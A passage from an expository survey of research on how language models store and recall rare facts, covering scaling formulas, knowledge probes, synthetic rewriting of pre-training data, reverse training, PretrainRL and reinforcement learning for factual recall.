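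People who could read the relevant background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the roughly 30% of documents that were relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, which is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. But the experiment compares many documents with none, so it does not show how much a few more would add for a rare fact.

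Collecting more of the same kind of text may not add much. Kandpal and colleagues expected that a dataset five times larger would bring only small gains on rare facts. They also compared five datasets that different groups had built in different ways and found that all five were strong and weak on much the same facts (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97), so another large web crawl would mostly repeat what was already common.

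### A formula for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined the effects of model size and amount of data in a single formula. They asked 16 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. All were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token.

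An automated service looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and compared its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with the records it found. A language model then judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1, which Smith and colleagues fitted with

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

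P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where its output is close to 0 or 1 and steepest where its output is 0.5. The table gives the formula's predictions around the middle of the curve.

| Parameters | Works on the topic | Predicted quality |
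|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 10,000 | 0.35 |
| 70 billion | 100,000 | 0.46 |
| 700 billion | 10,000 | 0.70 |

In this example, ten times as much literature adds 11 points, and ten times as many parameters adds 35. Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the data. These lines have gentler slopes because they also run through the flat ends of the curve. In these fits, ten times as many parameters added about 22 points within the Llama family, and ten times as much literature added about 8 points across all four families.

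The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in quality (an R² of 0.60). Size alone explains 42%, and the topic's literature adds another 18 percentage points. Within individual model families, size explains 74–94% of the variation, but each fit uses only three to six models. Size and topic also leave out much about how a model was made. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.05 and cited first authors called Smith on all 24 topics. By the formula, a model would need more than 20 times as many parameters to close that gap through size alone.

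A larger literature may also help by giving a model more papers to choose from, which has little to do with how often it has seen each fact. A model asked about energy can list ten of the most famous papers among millions, but on rural school dropout it has to recall almost a third of everything published. The number of works therefore measures both how much choice the model has and how often it has seen the topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S partly counts distinct facts and that a model may choose the references it is most confident in.

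Their comparison of citation counts is less exposed to this objection, because every model faced the same topics. Among correct references, the median paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model could evidently reach further into the less-cited literature. (Smith co-founded the company that checked the references, but his four co-authors compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94% agreement and no fabricated reference that it had accepted as real.)

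The quality score mixes encoding with recall. A model might complete a paper's title from the surrounding text but still not produce it when asked for references on the topic. Smith and colleagues' explanation involves both. They suppose that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another during retrieval. A frequent fact has a stronger signal, and a larger model has less interference. If they are right, adding parameters helps a model both store more facts and recall them, which would fit the rising recall rate in the Gemma family.

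### Do newer models of the same size know more?

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on facts they cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, including 557 from Wikidata and 345 about computer scientists. Six reference models of increasing capability determined the tiers. For example, a question belongs to tier 3 if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong.

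Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points overall, but the gain depended heavily on how rare the fact was. It was largest in tier 4, at 30 points, and only 2 points in tier 7.

Li's selection of questions probably strengthened the relationship with size. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a less capable reference model had answered them correctly and a more capable one had not, so the remaining questions were bound to favour larger models to some extent. However, the relationship has some support from SimpleQA, a test built in another way, on which size explained 90% of the variation in the scores that developers had published for ten open models.

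Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier synthetic test, models that used less than 9% of their parameters at a time lost only about a quarter of their capacity. A developer can therefore add room for facts without increasing the computation per token proportionally.

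Newer models did not seem to store more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month. The 95% confidence interval was −0.04 to 0.33, which still allows for a gain of about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the corresponding gain was about 2 points a month. Refusals could also hide some improvement, because the factual benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, refused 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

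The first version of Li's paper, published in April 2026, also used the results to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a scoring error and judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, then changed the scoring and removed faulty questions. The figures above come from the revised version. Sturgeon and Chan still found the relationship with size, and still found no clear trend over time.

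The benchmark also shows that models may not know a fact even when its subject is famous. For things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure things, with articles in one to five editions, the rates were 30% and 26%. Text about a famous bridge repeats its name constantly but rarely gives its opening date. Li found that models knew the founding years of journals better than the journals' prominence would predict, but the founding years of towns much worse. A developer who adds data to fix an encoding failure therefore needs text that states the missing fact, because more text about its subject may not be enough.

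### Is encoding nearly complete?

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts in WikiProfile, but it answered only 44% of the tier 6 questions in Li's benchmark correctly. The best models answered 22–28% of tier 7 questions correctly. These results are compatible because Li's hardest questions concern more obscure facts than WikiProfile's and lack the passage included in WikiProfile's encoding tasks.

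Both differences lower Li's scores, so it is hard to know how many of the additional errors come from missing facts. Some clearly don't, since DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16.5% of tier 6 questions correctly without thinking and 46.4% with it. Thinking may have produced some lucky guesses, but it can't have added facts to the weights. The hardest tiers also consist of questions that strong models had already failed, so a score of 28% on them is a poor measure of how many of the world's rare facts a model stores.

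A direct comparison would use WikiProfile's encoding tasks on facts as rare as those in tiers 6 and 7, with a passage from the page on which each fact appears, but none of these studies did this. WikiProfile suggests that encoding failures would be more common for such rare facts, since GPT-5 had more of them on the least-viewed pages, and most people, firms and local events have no Wikipedia page.

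The near-saturation result is therefore best read as a finding about fairly prominent facts. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly write that scaling has improved average performance, while failures persist on rare, specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge.

### What would the rarest facts cost?

Every projection of how large a model would have to be to know rare facts has been very large. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, and estimated that competitive accuracy would require about one quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Smith and colleagues calculated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their published coefficients give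 about 33 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.43 on that topic and 0.90 on climate change.

Neither number is reliable, because both estimates extend a curve far beyond the models it was fitted to, and the gap between Llama and Qwen shows how much such a curve depends on training. Still, both imply that increasing model size alone is a poor way to get a model to learn the rarest facts.

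For a single neglected topic, adding text looks far easier than enlarging the model. By Smith and colleagues' formula, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach a quality score of 0.5 on a topic with 32 works, while a 405-billion-parameter model would reach the same score if the topic had about 780 works. On this estimate, a developer would need to write or find about 750 more documents instead of adding about 700 billion parameters. But the formula describes a correlation, so the new documents might not have this effect. They would also have to repeat the facts the developer cares about, and new papers on a topic usually add facts of their own.

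The requirements change when a developer wants a model to store a vast number of rare facts. Suppose there are a billion, each worth 16 bits, like the birth dates in the synthetic biographies. At Allen-Zhu and Li's best rate, 8 billion parameters could store them, but the model would have to see each fact 1,000 times. If each mention took a 15-token sentence, this would come to 15 trillion tokens, about two and a half times all of Olmo 3's pre-training. With 100 mentions each, the facts would need 16 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. This estimate doesn't account for the other training text, which would reduce how much the model stores.

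By this estimate, the model has room for the facts, and the harder part is showing them to it often enough. A fact that appears on two or three web pages is not stated 100 times, so a developer would have to repeat those pages many times or produce new versions of them. That choice also affects whether the model can later recall what it has stored.

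## Can pre-training data be changed so that stored facts are easier to recall?

In a controlled 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model's ability to answer questions about the facts in a text can depend on whether its pre-training data repeats the text or rewrites it. A model trained on one version of each text memorised the texts almost perfectly but failed nearly all the questions. Fine-tuning it on examples of such questions did not help, which suggests that recall also depends on pre-training.

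### Biographies a model memorised but could not use

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave them biographies like those in their later work on storage capacity. In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, one for each detail, always in the same order from birth date to place of work. They trained a small model with 124 million parameters on these texts alone, repeating each one 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half. The model could learn the form of the questions from fine-tuning, but it had to recall the test answers from the biographies.

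When the model continued a biography, it predicted the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. By the behavioural definition of encoding, it had stored the facts. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, so it averaged about 5% on the other five details. Always answering "New York" would have scored 13.7% on place of work. A model five times larger, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. A lighter form of fine-tuning failed too, and because it leaves the original weights unchanged, the model is unlikely to have forgotten the biographies.

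The researchers then kept the model and training settings the same and changed only how the biographies presented the facts.

| Biographies in pre-training | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| One wording, one fixed order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order per person | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders per person | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

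To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden state at several points in the biography. With a single fixed biography, the probe was right about 2% of the time until the last token before the employer's name, where it was right almost every time. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was right 99.9% of the time before the text had given any of the six details.

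The model trained on fixed biographies had therefore linked the employer to everything that came before it, roughly "born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta". Next-token training rewards the use of any context that predicts the next word, and this context predicts it perfectly. But a question about the employer supplies only the person's name. Shuffling breaks up the fixed sequence, so the name becomes the only reliable clue. The model could sometimes answer questions about the birth date because the date always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies.

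By the usual test, this is a recall failure, though one could also say that the model never stored the link between the name and the employer, only a text that contains both. Either way, changing the pre-training data fixed the problem, and supervised fine-tuning after pre-training did not. The experiment did not include RL. The model would presumably do better if it recited the biography before answering, because that would give it the context it had learned to rely on.

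Including questions about half the people in pre-training, instead of introducing them later, raised accuracy on questions about the other half to 86.6%, even with one fixed biography per person. However, the mixture contained four question entries for every biography, a far higher ratio than in any normal pre-training corpus.

Giving a model varied biographies of some people can also help it recall facts about others, which matters more for real models than the previous result. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and left the original people with one each. After fine-tuning on questions about only the celebrities, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. The model apparently learned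 from the celebrities to link this kind of detail to a name, and did the same for people with only one biography.

The web contains many differently worded biographies of famous people, so commercial models have probably learned to store common kinds of facts in a way that lets them be recalled. The almost total failure in the simplest version of the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often recall fails in practice. Failure seems more likely for facts that nearly always appear in one fixed format, such as catalogue entries.

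### Writing new text about the same documents

The web may have no second version of a company's internal documents or an obscure book. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a language model to write the missing text. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo first reads a document and lists the people, places and concepts in it. It then gets the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes a passage about how they are related. A document with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method can produce a lot of text without repeating itself.

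The researchers used EntiGraph to expand 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. They continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on this text, mixed with general web text, and then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions that named the article but did not supply it. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Without this training, the base model reached 60.4% when a search system supplied passages from the articles, so the training produced 80% of the accuracy gain that search did.

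Training on the original articles alone left the model slightly worse than before. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as text was added than it did with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the articles, so the new text did not just pass on what GPT-4 already knew.

Yang and colleagues think that EntiGraph adds no knowledge but "rearranges" what the documents contain. Suppose a document mentions in one chapter that Ada Quill designed Harrow Bridge and in another that the bridge crosses the River Tane. A model that only memorises what it reads learns both links but not the one between Quill and the river. EntiGraph may write a passage that states it outright. The researchers turned this idea into a formula for accuracy after t synthetic passages:

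accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here p is the share of links that the documents state directly, and C governs how many more a reader could work out by combining those. Links of type k make up a share μₖ of the links that must be worked out, and each new passage states any given one of them with probability aₖ. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and accuracy levels off at p + C, because rewriting cannot supply a link that does not follow from the documents. The curve fits the measured accuracies well, but a formula this flexible could fit many smoothly rising curves.

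In this mathematical model, the gain comes entirely from storage, because the weights don't contain the link between Quill and the river until a passage states it. The real text also repeats the original facts in new contexts, which made the biographies usable, so the test can't separate the effect of adding links from the effect of repeating facts. The test was also multiple choice, with four options, and the model could reason before answering, so the task required less recall than an open question would.

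### Letting the model choose how to rewrite

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose the form of the new training text. The model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or drawing analogies. It then applies each proposal to the document separately, and the results become training text. In one variant, the prompt also describes the kind of test the model will later be given.

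They tested the method on 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each approach in the table used about 4 billion words of synthetic text, except for repetition of the original pages.

| Training text made from the relevant pages | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% |
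| Active Reading | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% |

The last figure matches the 65.9% that the untrained base model scored with the right page in front of it. (A stronger model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.6% with the page, so the questions still left room for improvement.)

A method could do well here simply because its text includes more of the answers. To check this, Lin and colleagues searched each kind of synthetic text for the answers to 100 questions. The question-and-answer text contained the most answers but produced lower accuracy than Active Reading. The Active Reading texts resembled one another less than the other methods' texts did, so variety again seems to matter, this time with real facts. However, the researchers checked only whether each answer appeared at least once, so one method may still have repeated the answers more often than another.

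The amount of text can also distort such comparisons. *SPA*, a 2026 comparison of methods for adding knowledge, found that five synthetic samples per passage gave 58.2% accuracy on a set of 200 passages, and that 27 samples gave higher accuracy. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each rewriting method the same number of words.

Several methods include questions in the training text they generate, and *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) suggests that these questions may teach a model how to use its knowledge as well as what to store. That would fit the results from mixing questions into the pre-training biographies.

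### Does rewriting work at the scale of pre-training?

The pages behind the SimpleQA questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues expanded this collection to 4 and then 16 times its size by adding rewritten versions of other pages, accuracy on the original questions fell sharply. They reversed the decline by using larger weight updates and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text. More training on the tested facts cannot explain the recovery, because the number of training steps on the original pages stayed the same.

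The errors during the decline were often plausible. One model named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in another year, so it had evidently stored something about the award but could not produce the right winner. Lin and colleagues do not know whether the ordinary text restored an ability the model needed for answering or made its weights better able to take in new facts.

They then rewrote all 6 million articles into 1 trillion tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on four passes through this text and an equal amount of ordinary text. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test was 23.5%, compared with 7.3% for the base model, 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B and 24.9% for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy rose much less on tests with more common facts, from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on TriviaQA.

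This is strong evidence that a small model can learn many more rare facts than it usually does. But the extra training came to 8 trillion tokens, more than all of Olmo 3's pre-training. Lin and colleagues compared WikiExpert with its base model and with larger models, but not with an 8-billion-parameter model trained for just as long on the original articles. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from rewriting and how much from additional training.

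Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, provide a cleaner comparison because the model that rewrote the data had seen no other data and so could not have added facts from elsewhere. They had a model rewrite its own training data, then trained another model of the same size on the result. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted text better than the best model trained on the natural text alone. However, a model can get better at predicting text without answering more factual questions correctly.

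Rewriting can also damage facts. In experiments with Portuguese text, *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) found that rewriting good sources improved a 7-billion-parameter model's overall results but slightly lowered its scores on some general-knowledge tasks, possibly because the rewriting distorted facts. One way to guard against this is to start from individual facts instead of whole documents and check how many of them appear in the new text, as *AFCS* (2026) does.

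### Training on text in reverse

Paraphrases of a text may still mention two things in the same order, in which case they don't reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) points out that next-token training on text where A always comes before B does not ensure that the model can recall A when given B.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. They reversed the texts in four ways: token by token, word by word, word by word with names left intact, and in short random segments that keep their internal order. With names intact, a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise".

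On the invented biographies, a normally trained model could never give a person's full name from the six details. Reversing the text while keeping names intact raised accuracy to 99%, and reversing it in random segments worked about as well. Reversing it by single words or tokens failed because the model learned the parts of each name in the wrong order. Even the successful methods had near-zero accuracy when the question gave only the birth date. This is the same problem the fixed biographies had, in the other direction. The name comes after all six details in a reversed biography, so the model links it to the whole combination rather than to any single detail.

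The researchers also pre-trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on real text. The standard model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the reverse-trained one on half that text in both directions, which took the same amount of compute. The standard model correctly named the famous child of a given parent 0.9% of the time, and the best reverse-trained model did so 3.6% of the time. With ten attempts per question, the figures were 3.9% and 10.4%. But on the easier task of naming a celebrity's parent, the reverse-trained model scored 0.8%, compared with 1.6% for the standard model, and its average on nine standard tests was also lower, at 47.6% rather than 49.4%. The low accuracies on the parent and child questions give little idea of how reverse training would affect a large model.

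The method also works in fine-tuning. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented statements of the form "[name] is [description]", it could not answer any of the questions that gave the description and asked for the name. When they added reversed segments to the fine-tuning text, it answered 99% of them.

In all these experiments, the training text contained the tested facts in both orders. The results fit the view that a normally trained model lacks the reverse link and that reversed text adds it. But they do not rule out Calderon and colleagues' view that models already store the link in both directions, because the extra training could have strengthened a weak link.

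### PretrainRL: lowering the wrong answers

Another approach tries to weaken the false answers that a model prefers. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. Suppose a corpus mentions red shoes from brand A 1,000 times as often as blue shoes from brand B. A model can then do well in training by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand. The researchers describe training as roughly maximising

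ξ₁P(o₁ | s₁, p) + ξ₂P(o₂ | s₂, p),

where s is the subject (the brand), p the property (the colour), o the answer, and ξ the number of times the fact appears. If ξ₁ is far larger than ξ₂, the model loses little by getting the second fact wrong. The formula slightly overstates the problem, because the actual training objective uses logarithms and so penalises a very low probability for the rare fact more heavily.

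Liu and colleagues use beam search to find the false answers that compete with the correct one. At each token, beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers and extends them, which produces a ranked list of complete answers. After removing the correct answer, they pool the most frequent answers for each type of question, such as the composers that appear most often. They then pair each correct answer with five false ones drawn at random from the top 20.

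The training combines two losses:

L = L_DPO + λL_CT,

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(o₊ | x) / π₀(o₊ | x)] − β log [π(o₋ | x) / π₀(o₋ | x)]).

Here x is the question, o₊ the correct answer and o₋ a false one. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, and σ the S-shaped function from the formula for model size. The constant β controls the strength of the DPO loss. L_CT is the ordinary next-token loss on the question and its correct answer, and λ sets its weight. (Despite the method's name, this is DPO plus continued pre-training, not RL in the sense of scoring the model's own answers as it trains.)

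DPO alone can lower its loss without making the correct answer more likely. If the correct answer's probability stays at 0.1% and the false one's drops from 40% to 4%, the loss falls exactly as much as if the correct answer's probability had risen tenfold. The next-token loss directly pushes up the correct answer's probability. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many rare facts.

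| Training | Accuracy | Correct answer among the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Continued training alone | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 66.4% |

The improvement over continued training suggests that making false answers less likely helps, but the benefit depends on which false answers the training targets. When the researchers chose generally popular false answers instead of the ones the model was most likely to give, accuracy reached only 24.8%, lower than when training used no false answers. However, the baseline reported with that figure conflicts with the one in the main results.

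Liu and colleagues seem to have trained the model on the test questions. They describe no separate test set. After cleaning, PopQA contained about 12,500 questions, and three copies of these would account for the 38,000 training samples they report. The training template also repeats each question followed by its answer. Correct answers to the same questions would therefore show that the model can store the answers, but not that it can recall them in a new context.

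The researchers nevertheless describe the facts as latent in the original model. In their example, when asked what Yungay is the capital of, the model ranked the correct answer, "Yungay Province", 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. This is hardly evidence that the model had stored the fact, because the probability is so small and anyone could guess the answer from the question.

The results for a larger model also suggest that training stored new facts. Before training, Qwen3-14B had the correct answer among its top 50 for 41.6% of the questions. Afterwards, it answered 63.4% correctly. The correct answer must therefore have moved from outside the top 50 to first place for at least 21.8% of the questions. The model may already have stored some of those answers and ranked them lower, but reordering the top 50 alone cannot explain the gain.

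Liu and colleagues also claim that the method belongs in pre-training because post-trained models resist new knowledge. Their own comparison gives this only weak support:

| Qwen3-4B version | PopQA before | PopQA after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.1% | 37.7% | 24.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.7% | 33.2% | 22.5 |

On a second set of questions, the gains were 25.6 and 23.5 points. So the instruction-tuned model learned nearly as much as the base model.

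They also report that ordinary SFT reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 83.6% to 0.5%, whereas PretrainRL reduced it only to 81.0%. The collapse under SFT may have had more to do with the fine-tuning settings than with the stage of training. PretrainRL also lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%.

### Storage, recall or both?

To show that new training data improves recall, an experiment has to check that the model stored the facts under both the old and the new data. The biography experiment did this. Models trained on either dataset completed the biographies almost perfectly, but their accuracy on questions differed greatly. This refutes the claim that only post-training can fix recall failures, at least for small models and invented facts. It also shows that SFT cannot always make up for how a model learned a fact in pre-training.

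EntiGraph and Active Reading probably improve both storage and recall. Llama was almost certainly pre-trained on the relevant Wikipedia pages, but it may not have stored all the facts in them. Gemma3-12B, a somewhat larger model, failed to encode more than a third of the fairly prominent facts in WikiProfile, so many of the rarer SimpleQA facts were probably missing from Llama's weights. Researchers could find out how many SimpleQA facts were missing by running WikiProfile's completion tasks on them before and after each kind of training. If repeated pages and Active Reading led to the same completion scores but different answers to questions, the difference would be in recall.

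Whether reverse-order training makes stored facts easier to recall depends on whether each direction counts as a separate fact. PretrainRL is mainly evidence of storage rather than easier recall, because it gives the model the answers to the test questions.

Training on varied text about a rare fact gives the model more chances to store it and more contexts from which to recall it, so a developer can often use this fix without knowing whether storage or recall failed. The drawback is that the developer has to choose the facts in advance and pay to generate and train on the text, even for facts the model already stores.

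## Can post-training recover facts the model already stores?

Rewriting the training text requires a developer to decide in advance which facts a model should learn. Reinforcement learning might avoid this if training on one set of questions helped a model recall facts those questions didn't cover. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed EntiGraph, found this effect in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models gained about 10 percentage points on such facts in three of four tests. Some of the gain came from answers that were easier to grade, and the models made no consistent gain on the fourth and hardest test.

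### One update, step by step

Most experiments of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. A grader gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is then

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.

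Take the Boardwalk question with the same invented probabilities as before: 35% for one wrong band, 20% for Oasis, and the rest spread over other names. Suppose that eight samples contain the wrong band three times, Oasis once, and four other names once each. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The advantages are

- Oasis: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65;
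- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

The favourite wrong band appeared three times, so its total advantage is −1.13. We can roughly estimate the effect by treating each band name as a single choice, multiplying its probability by e raised to 0.1 times its total advantage, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. If the four other names had 5% each, Oasis would rise from 20% to about 26%, and the favourite would fall from 35% to about 31%. A second update from the same eight answers would make Oasis the most likely answer. Real updates work on tokens and are much smaller, but they change the probabilities in the same direction.

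If none of the eight answers is right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In this example, that would happen 17% of the time. The model also learns nothing from a group with eight right answers. In *KARL* (2026), which trained models on Natural Questions with right-or-wrong rewards, learning stopped for this reason once the answers within each group all scored the same. A right answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. With four right answers out of eight, each would have an advantage of only +1.

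In RL, the grader uses the reference answer, but the model trains only on its own answers. RL can still teach the model new facts about its training questions, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a recalled answer. An experiment on recall therefore has to test the model on facts that the training questions don't cover.

### Gains on facts outside the training questions

Yang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had already been through ordinary post-training. They prompted the models for a single short answer with no thinking beforehand, sampled five responses to each question, and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, to check which ones matched the reference. They trained the models for eight passes through as many as 10,000 questions.

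To keep training facts out of the test, the researchers looked for training questions similar to each test question and dropped the test question if Qwen2.5-72B judged that any of them asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They kept test questions that shared only an answer with a training question, so "who wrote Harry Potter?" could appear in the test when "who created Hermione Granger?" had appeared in training. Rewarding the model for a name in training may therefore have helped it with a few test questions.

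They compared RL with three other methods. SFT used the reference answers. DPO paired each reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. For rejection fine-tuning, they sampled answers from the model, trained it on a correct one with the SFT objective, and repeated the process with the updated model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Further training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
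|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| RL (GRPO) | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

The clearest result is on Natural Questions, where RL raised each model's score by 13 to 16 points. PopQA is weaker evidence for better recall, because SFT produced most of the same gain. PopQA asks about a small number of relations, such as a film's genre or a country's capital, and a model may do better simply by learning which answers are typical for each. On SimpleQA, Llama fell from 5.4% to 4.7% and Qwen from 4.2% to 3.9%, while OLMo rose from 3.6% to 4.3%.

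Models trained on one question set also improved on the others, again except for SimpleQA, so they probably hadn't just adapted to the style of one test. The choice of algorithm also made little difference, since PPO, an older RL method, gave similar results on Natural Questions.

RL also helped larger models. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 family on Natural Questions:

| Parameters | Before RL | After RL |
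|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 14 billion | 25.2% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion | 27.9% | 42.1% |
| 72 billion | 34.6% | 49.6% |

After RL, the smallest model almost matched the largest one before RL. All of the RL runs together took about 80 hours on one machine with eight processors, so this saves considerable money for someone who wants a cheap model to answer common questions. But the largest model gained just as much, and after RL it was still 15 points ahead of the smallest. We would expect these results if size mainly adds stored facts and RL mainly improves recall, but also if RL fixed some fault in the wording of answers that was equally common at every size.

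### Which errors does RL repair?

Before RL, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then took the questions that the model's greedy answer had gotten wrong and measured what share the model got right after RL. On Natural Questions, this share depended heavily on how often the right answer had appeared among the 128 samples.

| Right answers among 128 samples before RL | Questions repaired by RL |
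|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The middle row is the best evidence that RL helps with recall. It covers facts that the model got right about one time in ten before RL and that were not used in RL training. After RL, the right answer became the model's top answer for about half of these facts.

The last row is odd, because a model that answers correctly in more than half of its samples should rarely give a wrong greedy answer. This can happen if the right answer has several wordings that start differently, so that a wrong answer has the most probable first token, or if the grader rejects a right answer. Some of these repairs may therefore change the model's wording more than its recall.

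The first row is the hardest to interpret. An answer missing from 128 samples may still be stored, as the earlier discussion of repeated sampling showed, and Yang and colleagues think these facts were present but deeply suppressed. The trained model may also have become better at guessing. Yang's team did not test whether the models could complete a source passage, so nobody knows which of the repaired questions WikiProfile would have classed as recall failures.

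With one or two samples, the trained models did as well on Natural Questions as the original models did with 16 or 32. The trained models' lead at equal sample counts shrank as the number of samples rose to 256. This pattern is more consistent with RL changing the probabilities of answers than with it adding new facts. If a correct answer has a 3% probability, it will almost certainly appear at least once in 256 samples, so raising its probability to 60% makes the first sample much more likely to be correct but barely changes pass@256. If RL had added many facts that the original model could never produce, the trained model should have kept a clear lead.

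The narrowing gap doesn't prove that the original model stored all of these facts, because 256 attempts also give it many chances to guess correctly. But the trained model has the same number of chances. At the least, RL added few right answers that the models could not have produced before.

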